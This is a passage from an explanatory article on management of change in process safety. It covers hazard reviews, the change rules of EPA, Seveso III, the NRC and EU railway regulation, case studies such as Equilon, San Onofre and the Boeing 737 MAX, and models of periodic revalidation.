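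A closed circuit full of liquid has no room for the oil to expand as it heats, so the pressure rises. The extra volume is roughly ΔV = V × β × ΔT, where V is the cold volume, β is the fraction by which the oil expands per degree, and ΔT is the rise in temperature. If the circuit holds 10 m³ and the oil expands by 0.08% per degree, heating it from 20°C to 260°C adds 10 × 0.0008 × 240, or about 1.9 m³. Even a swing of 10°C in normal running adds 80 litres.

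The low-level alarm is the easiest safeguard to overlook because it would stay connected and show a normal reading for all ten days.

The actions then need their own review. The temporary expansion vessel also needs nitrogen, or it will bring back the moisture hazard that the original team found in the surge tank. This is why Mundy wants the risk assessment to cover the finalised design, and HSE puts the full HAZOP after the team has frozen the piping diagram.

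A HAZOP also does not replace ordinary engineering. A piping diagram shows which vessels a pipe connects, but usually not its height, bends or supports. The Flixborough by-pass would have appeared on such a diagram as a plain line from Reactor 4 to Reactor 6. A mechanical engineer therefore has to calculate the forces on the new pipe, design its supports and specify a strength test. By this stage, the manager may decide it is simpler to shut the plant down and repair the tank, and rejecting the request would be a good outcome of the review.

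### Authorisation, training and startup

Mundy recommends that a request that goes ahead be approved by someone whose seniority matches the risk that remains after the precautions. The people who assess the risk should also be sufficiently independent of the person who proposed the change. Some sites use a database that blocks a request from moving to the next stage until someone with the right competence has signed it.

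As well as updating the process safety information, the company must update any operating procedures that the change affects, under paragraph (l)(5). Neither requirement covers the PHA, so a company can correct its drawings and procedures and leave the old HAZOP rows unchanged until the next scheduled revalidation. It would be better to add the new rows straight away, since the reviewers of the next change will start from the HAZOP minutes.

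Under paragraph (l)(3), the employer must inform and train operators, as well as maintenance and contract workers whose jobs the change affects, before the affected part of the process starts up. BARPI reports that a French detergent plant abolished the night shift that transferred bleach between tanks. Four months later, in 2015, a production worker who had no training in the job started a pump while a valve was still closed. The resulting pressure shocks broke a pipe joint, and about 83 tonnes of dilute bleach leaked out.

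The last check before hazardous chemicals enter is the pre-startup safety review. Paragraph (i) requires one for every new facility, and for a modified facility if the modification is significant enough to change the process safety information. The employer must confirm that:

- the construction and equipment match the design specifications
- adequate safety, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place
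- a new facility has had a PHA and the employer has dealt with its recommendations, or a modified facility has met the requirements of paragraph (l)
- every employee involved in operating the process has finished training

The pre-startup review requires a PHA only for new facilities. A modified plant has to show that it followed its change procedure, so whether it needs a PHA depends on the open wording of paragraph (l)(2). The physical check is still valuable, because someone who walked along the surge tank by-pass with the drawing would notice a missing support or plate. But a change only to an operating procedure, such as a new order of startup steps, may not require a pre-startup review.

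The file stays open after startup. For a permanent change, someone has to finish the drawings and order the right spare parts. HSE's sequence of HAZOP studies ends with a safety audit after a few months of operation. The surge tank change is temporary, so the crew must remove the by-pass and the temporary vessel on time. If the repair takes three weeks, the company needs a new approval, because the team assessed the risk of only ten days of running this way.

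### Work that never enters the procedure

The other accident in the CSB's bulletin happened when staff improvised a response to an unusual situation. In November 1998, a storm cut the power at the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington, while heavy oil was flowing into a coke drum, a tall vessel in which the oil turns into solid coke. The drum was about 7% full, and the oil in its inlet pipe began to set, so the operators could not cool the drum in the normal way. The refinery had no written procedure for a partly filled drum. An internal team had recommended writing one after a similar problem in 1996, but nobody had finished it.

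About a day and a half after the power failure, the supervisor and operators met without an engineer. The bottom of the drum felt cool, and sensors on its outside read about 230°F (110°C), compared with 800°F (427°C) for a typical full drum. They decided it would be safe to open the drum after injecting some steam. The core was still hot, and when they lowered the bottom cover, petroleum vapour escaped and caught fire, killing six people. According to the CSB, a heat-transfer calculation would have shown that the drum needed weeks to cool, and a hazard analysis would probably have shown that the temperature readings were unreliable.

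The men at Equilon took precautions against toxic fumes by keeping the number of people near the drum low and giving breathing apparatus to the workers who unbolted it. But nobody outside the group checked their assumption about the temperature. The CSB emphasises that neither this accident nor the one in Baltimore began as an emergency that required a quick decision. It wants change procedures to cover abnormal situations and departures from normal operation, and operators to have defined limits so that they know when to ask for a review.

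The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry-sponsored body affiliated with the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, had recommended something similar in 1989. The CSB quotes its advice to have a "variance procedure" for situations not foreseen when the operating procedures were written. Staff would explain the planned deviation and its reasons, hazards, precautions and duration, and a suitably senior manager would have to approve it.

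### How often change failures appear in accident files

Several researchers have counted how often poor control of changes contributes to accidents. Baybutt reviewed 68 CSB investigations and found that process changes were an issue in about 23 of the accidents (34%). Among the 28 accidents at sites covered by the US process safety rule, they were an issue in about 11 (39%). He found an average of five issues per accident, so a bad change was not necessarily the sole or main cause. He thought the true percentages might be higher.

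Piong, Chin and colleagues (2017) used a larger sample in *The Contribution of Management of Change to Process Safety Accident*. They screened more than 1,000 cases from American, European, German and Japanese databases covering 1990 to 2015, and kept 630 that involved at least one element of process safety management. Across these accidents they recorded 1,633 failed elements, of which 149 were management of change. The paper reports this as 9.1% of accidents, but it is 9.1% of the recorded failures. If each of the 149 failures came from a different accident, the share is about 24% of the 630 accidents and less than 15% of all the cases screened.

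Piong and colleagues also sorted the 149 failures by type. Planned changes to equipment or systems accounted for 68, changes after a breakdown for 46, temporary changes for 15, administrative changes for 12 and organisational changes for 8. The categories overlap. Flixborough, their example of a temporary change, was equally a response to a breakdown. Piong and colleagues also repeat an earlier claim that 80% of large-scale incidents result from failures in management of change, far higher than any figure in their own data or Baybutt's.

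The problem looks smaller in *Factors contributing to US chemical plant process safety incidents* (Wang, Henriksen and colleagues, 2021), which coded 79 incidents from CSB investigations and internal company reports using 18 possible factors. Wang and colleagues counted a management-of-change failure if a site had no procedure, did not use the one it had, or carried it out inadequately. These failures were not among the top five factors at any of the three levels of severity, while design and preventive maintenance were among the top five at all three. In the inspection records they examined for the same industry, though, management of change was the fifth most cited paragraph of the process safety rule.

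The newest study, *From Reports to Insights* (Al-Douri, Farmer and colleagues, 2026), covers 81 incidents between 2020 and 2025 that the CSB summarised but did not fully investigate. It assigns each incident one primary factor and any number of secondary ones. Equipment integrity was the primary factor in 22 incidents, human and organisational factors in 19, and operating procedures in 11. All other factors, including management of change, were primary in at most 29 incidents combined.

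Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers code incidents. Al-Douri and colleagues note in their definition of design failures that later modifications often introduce the unintended hazards. One researcher could therefore reasonably code a badly designed by-pass as a design failure, and another could reasonably code it as a failure of change control. An investigator writing a short incident summary may also leave out whether anyone reviewed a change, and researchers can only code what the investigator wrote down.

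Even perfect coding would not show how well change reviews work, because a change that a team reviewed properly and made safe leaves no accident to count. If plants reviewed 95 of every 100 changes and half of all change-related accidents followed a review, an unreviewed change would be 19 times as likely to lead to an accident as a reviewed one, even though the accident counts would be equal. That comparison would still need care, since plants may review their most dangerous changes most thoroughly. None of these studies reports how many changes the plants made or how many they reviewed.

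Visits to working plants avoid part of this problem because they do not depend on an accident having happened. In *Common Failures in Management of Change*, Clarke (2019) draws on nearly 25 years of site visits as an insurer's risk engineer. He doubts that he sees any element of process safety management abused more often than management of change, except possibly permits to work. This is one experienced person's impression, but it agrees with the inspection records more closely than the accident rankings do.

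Plants can also measure how well they manage changes. Mundy suggests counting the temporary changes past their due date and the permanent ones still open six months after the work. These counts measure whether people finish the process, but a team can complete every form on time and still miss the hazard. A plant could test for missed hazards more directly by having a second team redo a sample of reviews without seeing the first team's results, then counting the hazards that only one team found.

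## Written tests for when a change requires a new safety analysis

Most chemical companies write their own criteria for how much analysis a change needs, but some regulators have set a legal test for when an ordinary change review is no longer enough. When a change meets that test, some American chemical plants must do a new hazard review, and European ones must re-examine their safety documents and inform the authorities. A US nuclear operator needs permission to make the change. A European railway must follow a prescribed risk assessment and bring in an independent assessor.

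### "Major" and "significant" changes

EPA's programme for preventing chemical accidents has three levels. Plants at the middle level do a "hazard review", which is simpler than a PHA and can follow a checklist. Under 40 CFR 68.50(d), they must also do a review "whenever a major change in the process occurs" and resolve every issue they find before starting up the changed process.

A definition elsewhere in the same eCFR part covers three kinds of major change:

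- the introduction of a new process, new process equipment or a new regulated substance
- a change in process chemistry that alters the safe operating limits
- any other alteration that "introduces a new hazard"

An engineer can often recognise new equipment or a new temperature limit from the plant's documents, without knowing whether the change is dangerous. The clause about new hazards is broader, but it applies only after somebody has found the hazard. It also leaves out changes that make an existing hazard worse. A plant that ran a vessel at a higher pressure, with the same equipment and chemistry, could argue that it had made no major change. California's current refinery rule does cover worsened hazards.

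Companies in the programme also send EPA a risk management plan, which summarises their hazards and precautions. Under 40 CFR 68.190(b)(5), in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), they must update the plan within six months of "a change that requires a revised PHA or hazard review". But they must update it by the time the amount of a regulated substance first exceeds its threshold, as EPA's *When must RMPs be submitted, updated, and corrected?* explains.

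For a plant that does hazard reviews, a major change leads to a new review, which leads to an updated plan. The link is weaker for a plant that does a PHA, because EPA's management-of-change rule, like OSHA's paragraph (l), does not specify when a change requires a revised PHA. A company that never decides to revise its PHA after a change may therefore not trigger the six-month deadline before its next five-year review.

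EPA sets a numerical threshold for one part of the analysis. Companies must estimate how far the harmful effects of their worst-case release would reach. According to EPA's *When to Revise OCA*, they must redo this estimate within six months if a change could reasonably be expected to double or halve the distance. Two engineers are likely to agree on the answer, but the test is coarse. In the usual formula for vapour-cloud explosions, the distance grows with the cube root of the mass of fuel, so a plant would have to put eight times as much fuel in its largest vessel to double the distance. The test also doesn't consider how likely a release is.

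The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), usually called Seveso III, divides sites into a lower tier and an upper tier according to the quantities of dangerous substances they hold. Article 11 applies to a modification that could move a site from one tier to the other, or that "could have significant consequences for major-accident hazards". The operator must then review its notification to the authorities, accident-prevention policy, safety management system and safety report, update them where necessary, and give the authorities details of the updates before making the modification.

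The tier test is arithmetic, but Article 11 does not define how large a consequence must be to count as significant. The EU's AI Act has a similarly broad term, "substantial modification". The Seveso wording has two strengths. The word "could" means that an operator cannot ignore a serious accident just because it seems unlikely. Beneficial consequences also count, and Article 7(4) explicitly requires advance notice of a significant decrease in the quantity of a dangerous substance. This is sensible, because a safety report that describes a tank the site no longer uses is also out of date, and the fire service may still be planning around that tank.

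### Comparison with accidents already analysed

The US nuclear rule has a more detailed baseline to work from. Every power reactor has a final safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the accidents it might suffer and the calculations showing that it could cope with them. Under 10 CFR 50.59, set out in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the operator can change the plant or its procedures without permission if the change leaves that analysis largely intact. It needs a licence amendment from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if the change would alter the technical specifications, which are operating conditions built into the licence, or if it would do any of the following:

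1. make an accident in the report more frequent
2. make safety-related equipment in the report more likely to malfunction
3. make the consequences of an accident in the report worse
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction worse
5. create the possibility of a different type of accident
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that keeps radioactive material in
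8. depart from a calculation method described in the report

For frequency, likelihood and consequences, the threshold is "more than a minimal increase". The operator needs permission if a change meets any one of the eight criteria, and an improvement under one cannot offset a deterioration under another. For example, a change that makes one accident ten times rarer but another noticeably more frequent still needs permission.

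New accidents and new malfunctions have their own criteria because an increase can be measured only for something that already has an estimate. The criterion about methods keeps an operator from hiding a problem by switching to a more lenient calculation. The operator may still change part of a method if the results stay conservative or essentially the same, or adopt another method that the NRC has approved for the intended application.

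The eight criteria determine who has to approve a change, not whether the change is safe. Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015) make this point on behalf of the NRC's staff in *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*. An operator that needs no amendment still has to comply with the rules on design, testing and quality control.

"Minimal" also needs a definition. The NRC's staff proposed to treat an increase in an accident's consequences as minimal if it used up no more than 10% of the gap between the calculated radiation dose and the regulatory guideline. A separate guideline for each type of accident could impose a tighter limit. In 1999 an NRC advisory committee objected that nobody had properly justified the 10%, even though the staff and the industry agreed on it. The committee also wanted a better explanation of how to manage a series of small increases.

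The committee was right to worry about a series of changes. The rule treats earlier changes as part of the safety analysis report, so each new change starts from the latest figure. If every change uses 10% of the remaining gap, the fraction left after *n* changes is 0.9ⁿ, or about 0.48 after seven changes. An operator could use up more than half of the original gap without permission, unless it reached the tighter guideline first.

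In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting operators make some of these judgements using probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often different combinations of failures would damage the reactor. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes this method as optional. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) gives the limits. A single change would have to add less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ to the yearly frequency of core damage (one extra case in two million reactor-years), and the total frequency would have to stay below 10⁻⁴. The limits for a large early release of radioactive material are ten times lower.

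The limit on the total only loosely restricts how changes accumulate. A reactor with a core-damage frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁵, half the permitted total, could make about 100 changes just under the individual limit before reaching it. Operators would also have to show that the plant kept adequate safety margins and several layers of protection, which takes a lot of judgement. NRC staff currently check that judgement when an operator applies for a risk-based amendment. Under the proposal, operators would make it themselves. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supports the change but wants inspectors to concentrate on these judgements in their early audits. NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026), a set of slides for an August public meeting, gives December 2026 as the estimated date for the final rule.

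### Six factors for railway changes

A railway may not have an earlier analysis as detailed as a reactor's. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) therefore concentrates on features of the change itself. It covers technical and operational changes, as well as organisational changes that could affect operation or maintenance. Unless a member state has its own notified rule on significance, the company proposing the change first decides whether it affects safety at all. If it does, the company uses "expert judgement" to decide whether the change is significant, based on six criteria:

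- **Failure consequence:** the credible worst case if the changed system fails, allowing for safety barriers outside it
- **Novelty:** whether the change is new to the railway industry or to the company
- **Complexity:** how complicated the change is
- **Monitoring:** whether the company would be unable to monitor the change throughout the system's life and step in if necessary
- **Reversibility:** whether the company would be unable to return to the old system
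- **Additionality:** the significance of the change when the company also counts recent safety-related changes that it had judged not significant

Only the failure-consequence criterion directly concerns how bad an accident could be. Novelty and complexity suggest how likely the company is to have misunderstood the change, and monitoring and reversibility show how long a mistake might last. Like HSE's question about the worst possible accident, these four criteria can be applied without knowing what might go wrong. The Flixborough by-pass looked simple and easy to remove, but its novelty and the worst case would both have been reasons for a new safety analysis.

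The criteria have no scores or weights, and the regulation does not specify how many of them a change must meet, so two competent engineers could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the same change. Additionality is the most valuable of the six, because it makes the company look at several small changes together. To apply it, the company needs a good list of the changes it previously judged not significant. The regulation helps by requiring the company to document each decision.

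If the change is significant, the company must follow the risk management process in the European Commission's regulation, and an independent assessment body must check both the process and its results. If the change is not significant, the company must keep a record justifying that decision. Under a recital to the regulation, it should still apply its own safety method.

### One controller under every rule

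Suppose the example kerosene refinery replaces its furnace controller, and the separate relay that operates its low-flow shut-off, with one programmable unit. The sensors, pipes, operating limits and alarm settings stay the same. According to the manufacturer's records, the unit fails less often than either old device. An electrician could refit the old devices within a day. However, a single software fault could now open the gas valve and disable the shut-off at the same time.

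No real site would fall under all these rules. The table applies the wording of each as if it covered the refinery.

| Rule | What decides the answer | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| EPA hazard review, 68.50(d) | The unit is arguably new process equipment, and the shared fault is a new hazard | New review before startup, then an updated plan within six months |
| EPA distance test, 68.36(b) | The vessels hold the same amount of oil | No new calculation |
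| Seveso III, Article 11 | The tier stays the same; the operator has to judge whether the consequences could be significant | Uncertain |
| US nuclear rule, 50.59 | One malfunction can have a result that the earlier analysis did not consider | Permission needed |
| EU railway regulation | A failure could be severe and the unit is new to the company, but it is easy to monitor and remove | Uncertain |

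The nuclear rule gives the clearest answer if the reviewer notices the shared fault. The unit is more reliable, so the criterion on likelihood of malfunction gives no reason to object. The criterion on a different result does give one, because the earlier analysis treated a controller fault and a relay fault as separate events and so always assumed that one device could make up for the other. The proposed risk calculations would not remove this objection, since they apply only to the criteria on accident frequency and likelihood of malfunction. The NRC has asked for comments on whether its proposal would work for digital systems.

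EPA's definition probably covers the unit too, but for a weaker reason, which is that the unit is new process equipment. A new pump that posed no additional danger could also qualify, and the company would then have to do an unnecessary review. That is a smaller problem than missing the software fault.

A manager applying the railway regulation would be wrong to put a lot of weight on the electrician being able to refit the old devices. Being able to undo the change limits the harm from problems that build up slowly, such as frequent false alarms, but not from a fault that destroys the furnace the first time it happens.

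### The San Onofre steam generators

The nuclear rule was tested most publicly at San Onofre, a power station in southern California. A steam generator contains thousands of thin metal tubes. Hot, radioactive water from the reactor flows through them and boils clean water outside them to make steam for the turbine. The tube walls keep the radioactive water separate from the clean water.

Southern California Edison, the operator, replaced the steam generators in Unit 2 in January 2010 and those in Unit 3 in January 2011. It made both replacements under 50.59 and sought licence amendments only for changes to the technical specifications. This was normal practice. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), 53 of the 65 US plants with steam generators had replaced them under 50.59 since 1989, and six replacements had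 followed a licence amendment.

On 31 January 2012, one of Unit 3's new steam generators leaked after about a year of operation. Dapas and colleagues report an estimated dose to a member of the public of 0.00005 millirem, against a yearly limit of 100 millirem. But inspectors then found significant wear on more than 100 tubes that had been rubbing against each other, and similar wear on two tubes in Unit 2. Neither unit ran again, and Edison announced on 7 June 2013 that it would close them permanently.

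The rushing water and steam had made the U-shaped ends of the tubes vibrate. Because of a design error, conditions inside the generators were more severe than their designers expected. The NRC (2012) blamed faulty computer modelling, along with manufacturing issues. It later cited Edison for failing to verify the design, and rated the Unit 3 violation as having low-to-moderate safety significance.

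The dispute over 50.59 was about whether the NRC should have reviewed the design beforehand. Its inspectors had checked Edison's evaluation in 2009, as one of 35 items in a routine sample, and accepted that the replacement needed no amendment. After the leak, NRC specialists reread the evaluation and found that some of its conclusions had too little support. Edison had also left some changes in its calculation methods out of the screening records. The Office of the Inspector General found "no assurance" that the NRC had reached the right conclusion in 2009.

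NRC officials disagreed about whether Edison should have asked for an amendment. The former deputy head of the regional office thought that it should have, and that the NRC would not have approved the design. The leader of the inspection team thought, on the evidence the team had seen, that no amendment was necessary. The acting head of the NRC's reactor office said he could not tell. There was also an argument over the word "intended" in the rule, which lets an operator switch to another calculation method if the NRC has approved it for the "intended" application. The agency had settled a question about Edison's methods by pointing to its approval for "similar" applications at other plants.

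Dapas and colleagues replied that the problems with the 50.59 evaluation were "tangential to the technical cause". Those problems did not make the tubes vibrate, but the purpose of an amendment is to have the NRC's engineers review a design before anyone installs it. Nobody can know whether they would have found the error. The former official's confidence came after the leak, and reviewers who relied on the same computer model might have missed the error too.

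San Onofre shows a weakness in any test that compares a new design with an old analysis. The figures for the new design come from its designers. If their model underestimates the vibration, a comparison based on it will show no increase in risk, even if the person filling in the form is careful and honest.

The old analysis was also a problem, because NRC staff noticed that Edison had made many changes to the steam generators over 25 years without recording them in the safety analysis report. The agency was not checking closely enough to catch this. The Office of the Inspector General looked at 21 recent updates from operators and found that NRC project managers had reviewed only five within the required 90 days. Nine had waited more than a year.

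### The Boeing 737 MAX

When a manufacturer modifies an approved aircraft, US rules can limit the new certification review to the changed parts and the areas they affect. Boeing developed the 737 MAX from an earlier 737 under these rules. The new aircraft had larger engines in a different position, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

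Boeing originally intended MCAS to act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It activated only when sensors showed both a steep angle to the airflow and a high g-force, and it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests revealed a handling problem at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to correct it. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and removed the g-force condition, so one faulty angle sensor could trigger the system. False sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

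Later reviews found that the 2016 change had not prompted an adequate reassessment. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in June 2020 that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing the change to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people who decided how much training pilots needed told investigators that they had not known.

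The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, reported in October 2019 that the documents submitted to the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete, integrated function. The panel thought the procedure for modified aircraft worked well for separate changes but did not deal adequately with their cumulative effects, interactions between systems, or pilots' responses. The railway regulation's additionality criterion addresses cumulative effects, but only if someone knows about all the changes.

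Indonesian investigators of the first crash explained that Boeing had not done more analysis itself because it had classified an unintended activation of MCAS as "major", a step below "hazardous" and two below "catastrophic". With this rating, Boeing did not have to carry out the most detailed studies of how the system could fail. The rating depended on pilots recognising the problem and correcting it quickly. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off at the same time.

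A numerical trigger would probably have helped. The stabiliser limit rose more than fourfold, so a rule requiring a new analysis whenever a control system's authority doubled would have applied. But the FAA would have had to choose in advance which quantity to measure, and a rule based only on stabiliser movement would not have covered the loss of the g-force condition.

### Judging a hazard before analysing it

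Even when the test is written into law, someone still has to judge the danger before anyone has analysed it, so the circularity in a plant's own choice of method remains. EPA's clause about an alteration that "introduces a new hazard" is the clearest example. It leads to a review only when the company already knows about the new hazard, which leaves the review less to find. The problem also arose in practice with the 737 MAX, where an early rating based on a wrong assumption about pilots reduced the amount of analysis that might have corrected the mistake.

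Regulators and industry handle this in stages. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, published guidance in 2000 that the NRC accepts. The guidance begins with a short screening to decide whether a change needs a written evaluation against the eight criteria. Only the evaluation determines whether the operator needs an amendment. Under the railway regulation, a company first decides whether a change affects safety, then whether it is significant, and then carries out the full process if necessary.

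Staging solves the problem only if the first question is easier than the last. The nuclear rule does fairly well because it defines a change as something that affects a design function, the way operators perform or control that function, or an evaluation showing that it will work. An engineer can look up a valve's function in the safety analysis report without estimating the chance of an accident. The railway regulation does worse because its first question is whether the change affects safety. A manager who would miss a hazard in a full assessment is even more likely to miss it when answering that question.

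A screen that rejects almost everything also has to be very accurate. The NRC Office of the Inspector General reports that each reactor averages about 475 screenings and five full evaluations a year. If 1% of the roughly 470 changes that stop at screening should have gone further, the screen misses about five changes a year, as many as it sends to full evaluation. The actual error rate could be much lower, but inspectors would have trouble measuring it from a small sample every three years. At the average rate, San Onofre's two units would have produced about 2,850 screenings in three years, so even a sample of 35 would have covered little more than 1% of them.

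Written reasons help because they give someone else a chance to disagree. The nuclear rule requires a written evaluation showing why a change needs no amendment, and the railway regulation requires records even for changes that are not significant. But like the change forms at a chemical plant, these records cover only what the company thought to list.

Under all these rules, the company that wants the change also makes the first judgement. On the railways, an independent assessor is compulsory only if the company decides the change is significant, so a company can avoid outside scrutiny by deciding that it is not. Mundy's advice to keep assessors independent of the proposer would take little effort to follow at the screening stage.

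A company can also list changes that always go to a full evaluation, whatever the screener thinks of the danger. For the kerosene refinery, the list might include any change that puts a control and its emergency shut-off in the same device. The screener would then only have to check the wiring diagram.

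## Periodic revalidation and the changes it has to catch

A change review covers only the changes that somebody noticed and did not screen out. Revalidation is another chance to find the rest. At set intervals, a team compares the whole hazard analysis with the current plant and resolves any differences. Many companies did this before any rule required it, as CCPS noted in 2001 in the first edition of its book on revalidation.

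### Why change reviews are not enough

Some changes are never reviewed. The French plant whose smell spread as far as Paris had moved a tank without a review sixteen years earlier. Bridges, Tew and Massello (2018) point out in *Best Practices for PHA Revalidations* that reviewed changes can also combine to create a hazard that none of them created alone.

Suppose the surge tank in the example kerosene refinery has 2.25 m³ of free space for oil expansion. The formula used for the by-pass shows that 10 m³ of oil expands by about 1.92 m³ when heated from 20°C to 260°C. Now suppose that over four years the refinery raises the oil temperature to 270°C, fits a longer return pipe that holds another 1 m³ of oil, and replaces the tank with one that has 0.1 m³ less free space.

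| Changes in place | Space the oil needs (m³) | Free space (m³) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.92 | 2.25 |
| Hotter oil | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| Longer pipe | 2.11 | 2.25 |
| Smaller tank | 1.92 | 2.15 |
| Hotter oil, longer pipe | 2.20 | 2.25 |
| Hotter oil, smaller tank | 2.00 | 2.15 |
| Longer pipe, smaller tank | 2.11 | 2.15 |
| All three | 2.20 | 2.15 |

Any two of the changes are safe, but all three together overfill the tank by about 50 litres. A reviewer who knew about the hotter oil and the longer pipe would reject the smaller tank. If the crew had fitted the pipe without a change form, the reviewer would compare 2.00 with 2.15 and approve the smaller tank.

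Tighter engineering standards can also put an analysis out of date, and CSB's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016) describes one such case. A valve on a vessel's outlet can trap pressure inside if someone closes it by mistake. The American Petroleum Institute's 2007 standard let companies deal with this through administrative controls, such as locking the valve open. The January 2014 edition requires a relief device if the trapped pressure could exceed what the design code allows. A vessel that met the 2007 standard could therefore fall short of the 2014 edition without having been modified.

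Under paragraph (e)(6) of the US process safety rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, a team with the same mix of expertise as the original study required must update and revalidate each PHA at least every five years, so that it is "consistent with the current process". The five-year limit is the same however many changes a plant makes. Employers must also keep every PHA and revalidation for the life of the process, so a team can trace a doubtful statement back to the study that introduced it.

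The European requirement is broader. Under Article 10 of the Seveso III directive, the operator of an upper-tier site must review its safety report at least every five years and after any major accident at the site. It must also review the report when new facts or technical knowledge about safety justify it, either on its own initiative or at the authorities' request. That includes lessons from accidents elsewhere and, as far as possible, near misses. The American paragraph refers only to consistency with the process, so a company could comply with its wording while overlooking something chemists had learned since the last study.

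### Updating the old study or starting again

The second edition of CCPS's *Guidelines for Revalidating a Process Hazard Analysis* (2023) covers two approaches. In an update, the team keeps the old study and revises it for changes, incidents and new information. In a redo, the team starts again from current drawings and procedures. A team can also combine them, for example by redoing the nodes around a rebuilt furnace and updating the rest.

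Three questions guide the choice in the CCPS book:

- Have the requirements for the study changed significantly?
- Is the earlier PHA deficient or unacceptable?
- Have there been too many changes, or significant revelations from operating the plant?

How many changes are too many is hard to say in advance, and their spread across the plant probably matters more than the total. Forty changes in one node may justify redoing that node. If they are spread over forty nodes, an update team would have to reopen most of the study anyway, so redoing all of it would take little extra work.

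Bridges and colleagues provide a checklist for judging the earlier PHA. They ask whether the leader was competent in the method, whether the team was stable and included people with recent hands-on experience, and whether the method was rigorous enough for the process. They also ask whether the records show who took part, what information the team used and which past incidents it considered. One "no" probably means the PHA should be redone, although they concede that two is sometimes a better threshold. A few missing records can be reconstructed, but a study with many gaps leaves the next team too little to check.

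A "retrofit" falls between an update and a redo and repairs a specific omission. For example, if the original team studied normal operation but not startup, the new team can add startup and keep the rest of the study. This works only if the rest is sound.

Companies have an incentive to update a study rather than redo it, because updating takes less time. Bridges and colleagues estimate that a revalidation takes about two-thirds as long as an initial PHA, so a redo would take roughly one and a half times as long as an update. If the company has kept the study "evergreen" by revising it after every change, the revalidation takes only about a tenth of the original time. The team then focuses on finding missed changes, checking that the right people did each small study, and considering the changes in combination. Both figures are consultants' estimates from their own work, and the paper does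 not compare how many hazards each approach finds.

An update to a hazard analysis can repeat the old team's mistakes. *The Most Effective Approach to Updating PHAs* (2020), a conference poster, warns that sessions can become a "mind-numbing exercise in blind agreement with the previous PHA". People who read a completed row tend to ask whether it looks reasonable, while people who start with a blank row have to think of what could go wrong.

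The checklist does not fully solve this, since a competent team with good records can still miss a hazard. It would also help to redo a few nodes at every revalidation, using the blind repeat suggested for change reviews. If the team found serious hazards missing from the old study, the company would have good reason to redo the rest.

### How many missed changes remain

A simple model shows how much the quality of each revalidation matters. Suppose the plant misses *m* changes a year and holds a revalidation every *T* years. Each revalidation has a probability *d* of finding and correcting any particular missed change.

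Between revalidations, *mT* new missed changes build up. In the long run, each revalidation must remove that many on average, or the number would keep rising. If *B* changes are outstanding just before a revalidation, the team removes *dB* of them. So *dB = mT*, which gives *B = mT/d*. Just after the revalidation, *mT/d − mT* are left. The number then climbs steadily back to *mT/d*, so the average is halfway between the two:

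average number outstanding = *mT*(1/*d* − 1/2)

Suppose *m* = 4 and *T* = 5. If every revalidation finds everything, the number rises from 0 to 20 and averages 10. If each finds only half, the number moves between 20 and 40 and averages 30. To bring the average down to 10 without improving the revalidations, the plant would have to hold them every 20 months instead of every five years. Teams working at that pace might well become less thorough, which would reduce *d* and undo some of the gain. Preventing missed changes also helps, since halving *m* halves the average.

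The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of changes. Ten outstanding changes form 45 possible pairs, and thirty form 435. Most pairs will not interact, but the team has many more opportunities to overlook one that does.

The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The plant misses changes at a steady rate.
- Every missed change is equally easy to find, whatever happened at earlier revalidations.
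- The company corrects each one as soon as the team finds it.
- Only revalidations remove missed changes. In practice, an accident or a later project might also reveal one.
- The plant has been running long enough to reach the long-run average. If it starts with no missed changes and *d* is 0.5, the averages for the first four five-year periods are 10, 20, 25 and 27.5.

The least realistic assumption is that all changes are equally easy to find. Someone walking past would notice a new pipe but not a changed alarm setting. Suppose half of the missed changes have a 90% chance of being found at each revalidation and the other half have a 10% chance. The average chance for a newly missed change is still 50%, but the hard-to-find ones accumulate. In the five years after the sixth revalidation, an average of about 53 changes would be outstanding, compared with about 30 if all were equally easy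 to find. The long-run average would be about 101, although the plant would take more than a century to get close to it.

A company could estimate *d* by having two teams search separately for missed changes. If the second team found twelve and the first had found six of them, the first team's *d* would be about 0.5. This estimate would probably be too high, because both teams would tend to find the same changes, the ones that are easy to find.

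### The Williams Geismar explosion

At the Williams plant in Geismar, Louisiana, missed hazards and an incomplete repair left a vessel unprotected for twelve years. A distillation column there separated propylene from propane, using heat from two heat exchangers called reboilers. Hot water ran through tubes inside each reboiler and boiled the propane mixture around them. In the original design, both reboilers ran together with no valves between them and the column, so the relief valves on top of the column protected the reboilers too.

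Residue in the water gradually fouled the tubes, and the column had to stop while staff cleaned them. In early 2001, Williams installed valves so that one reboiler could run while the other stood by. Closing the new valves also cut a reboiler off from its relief valves.

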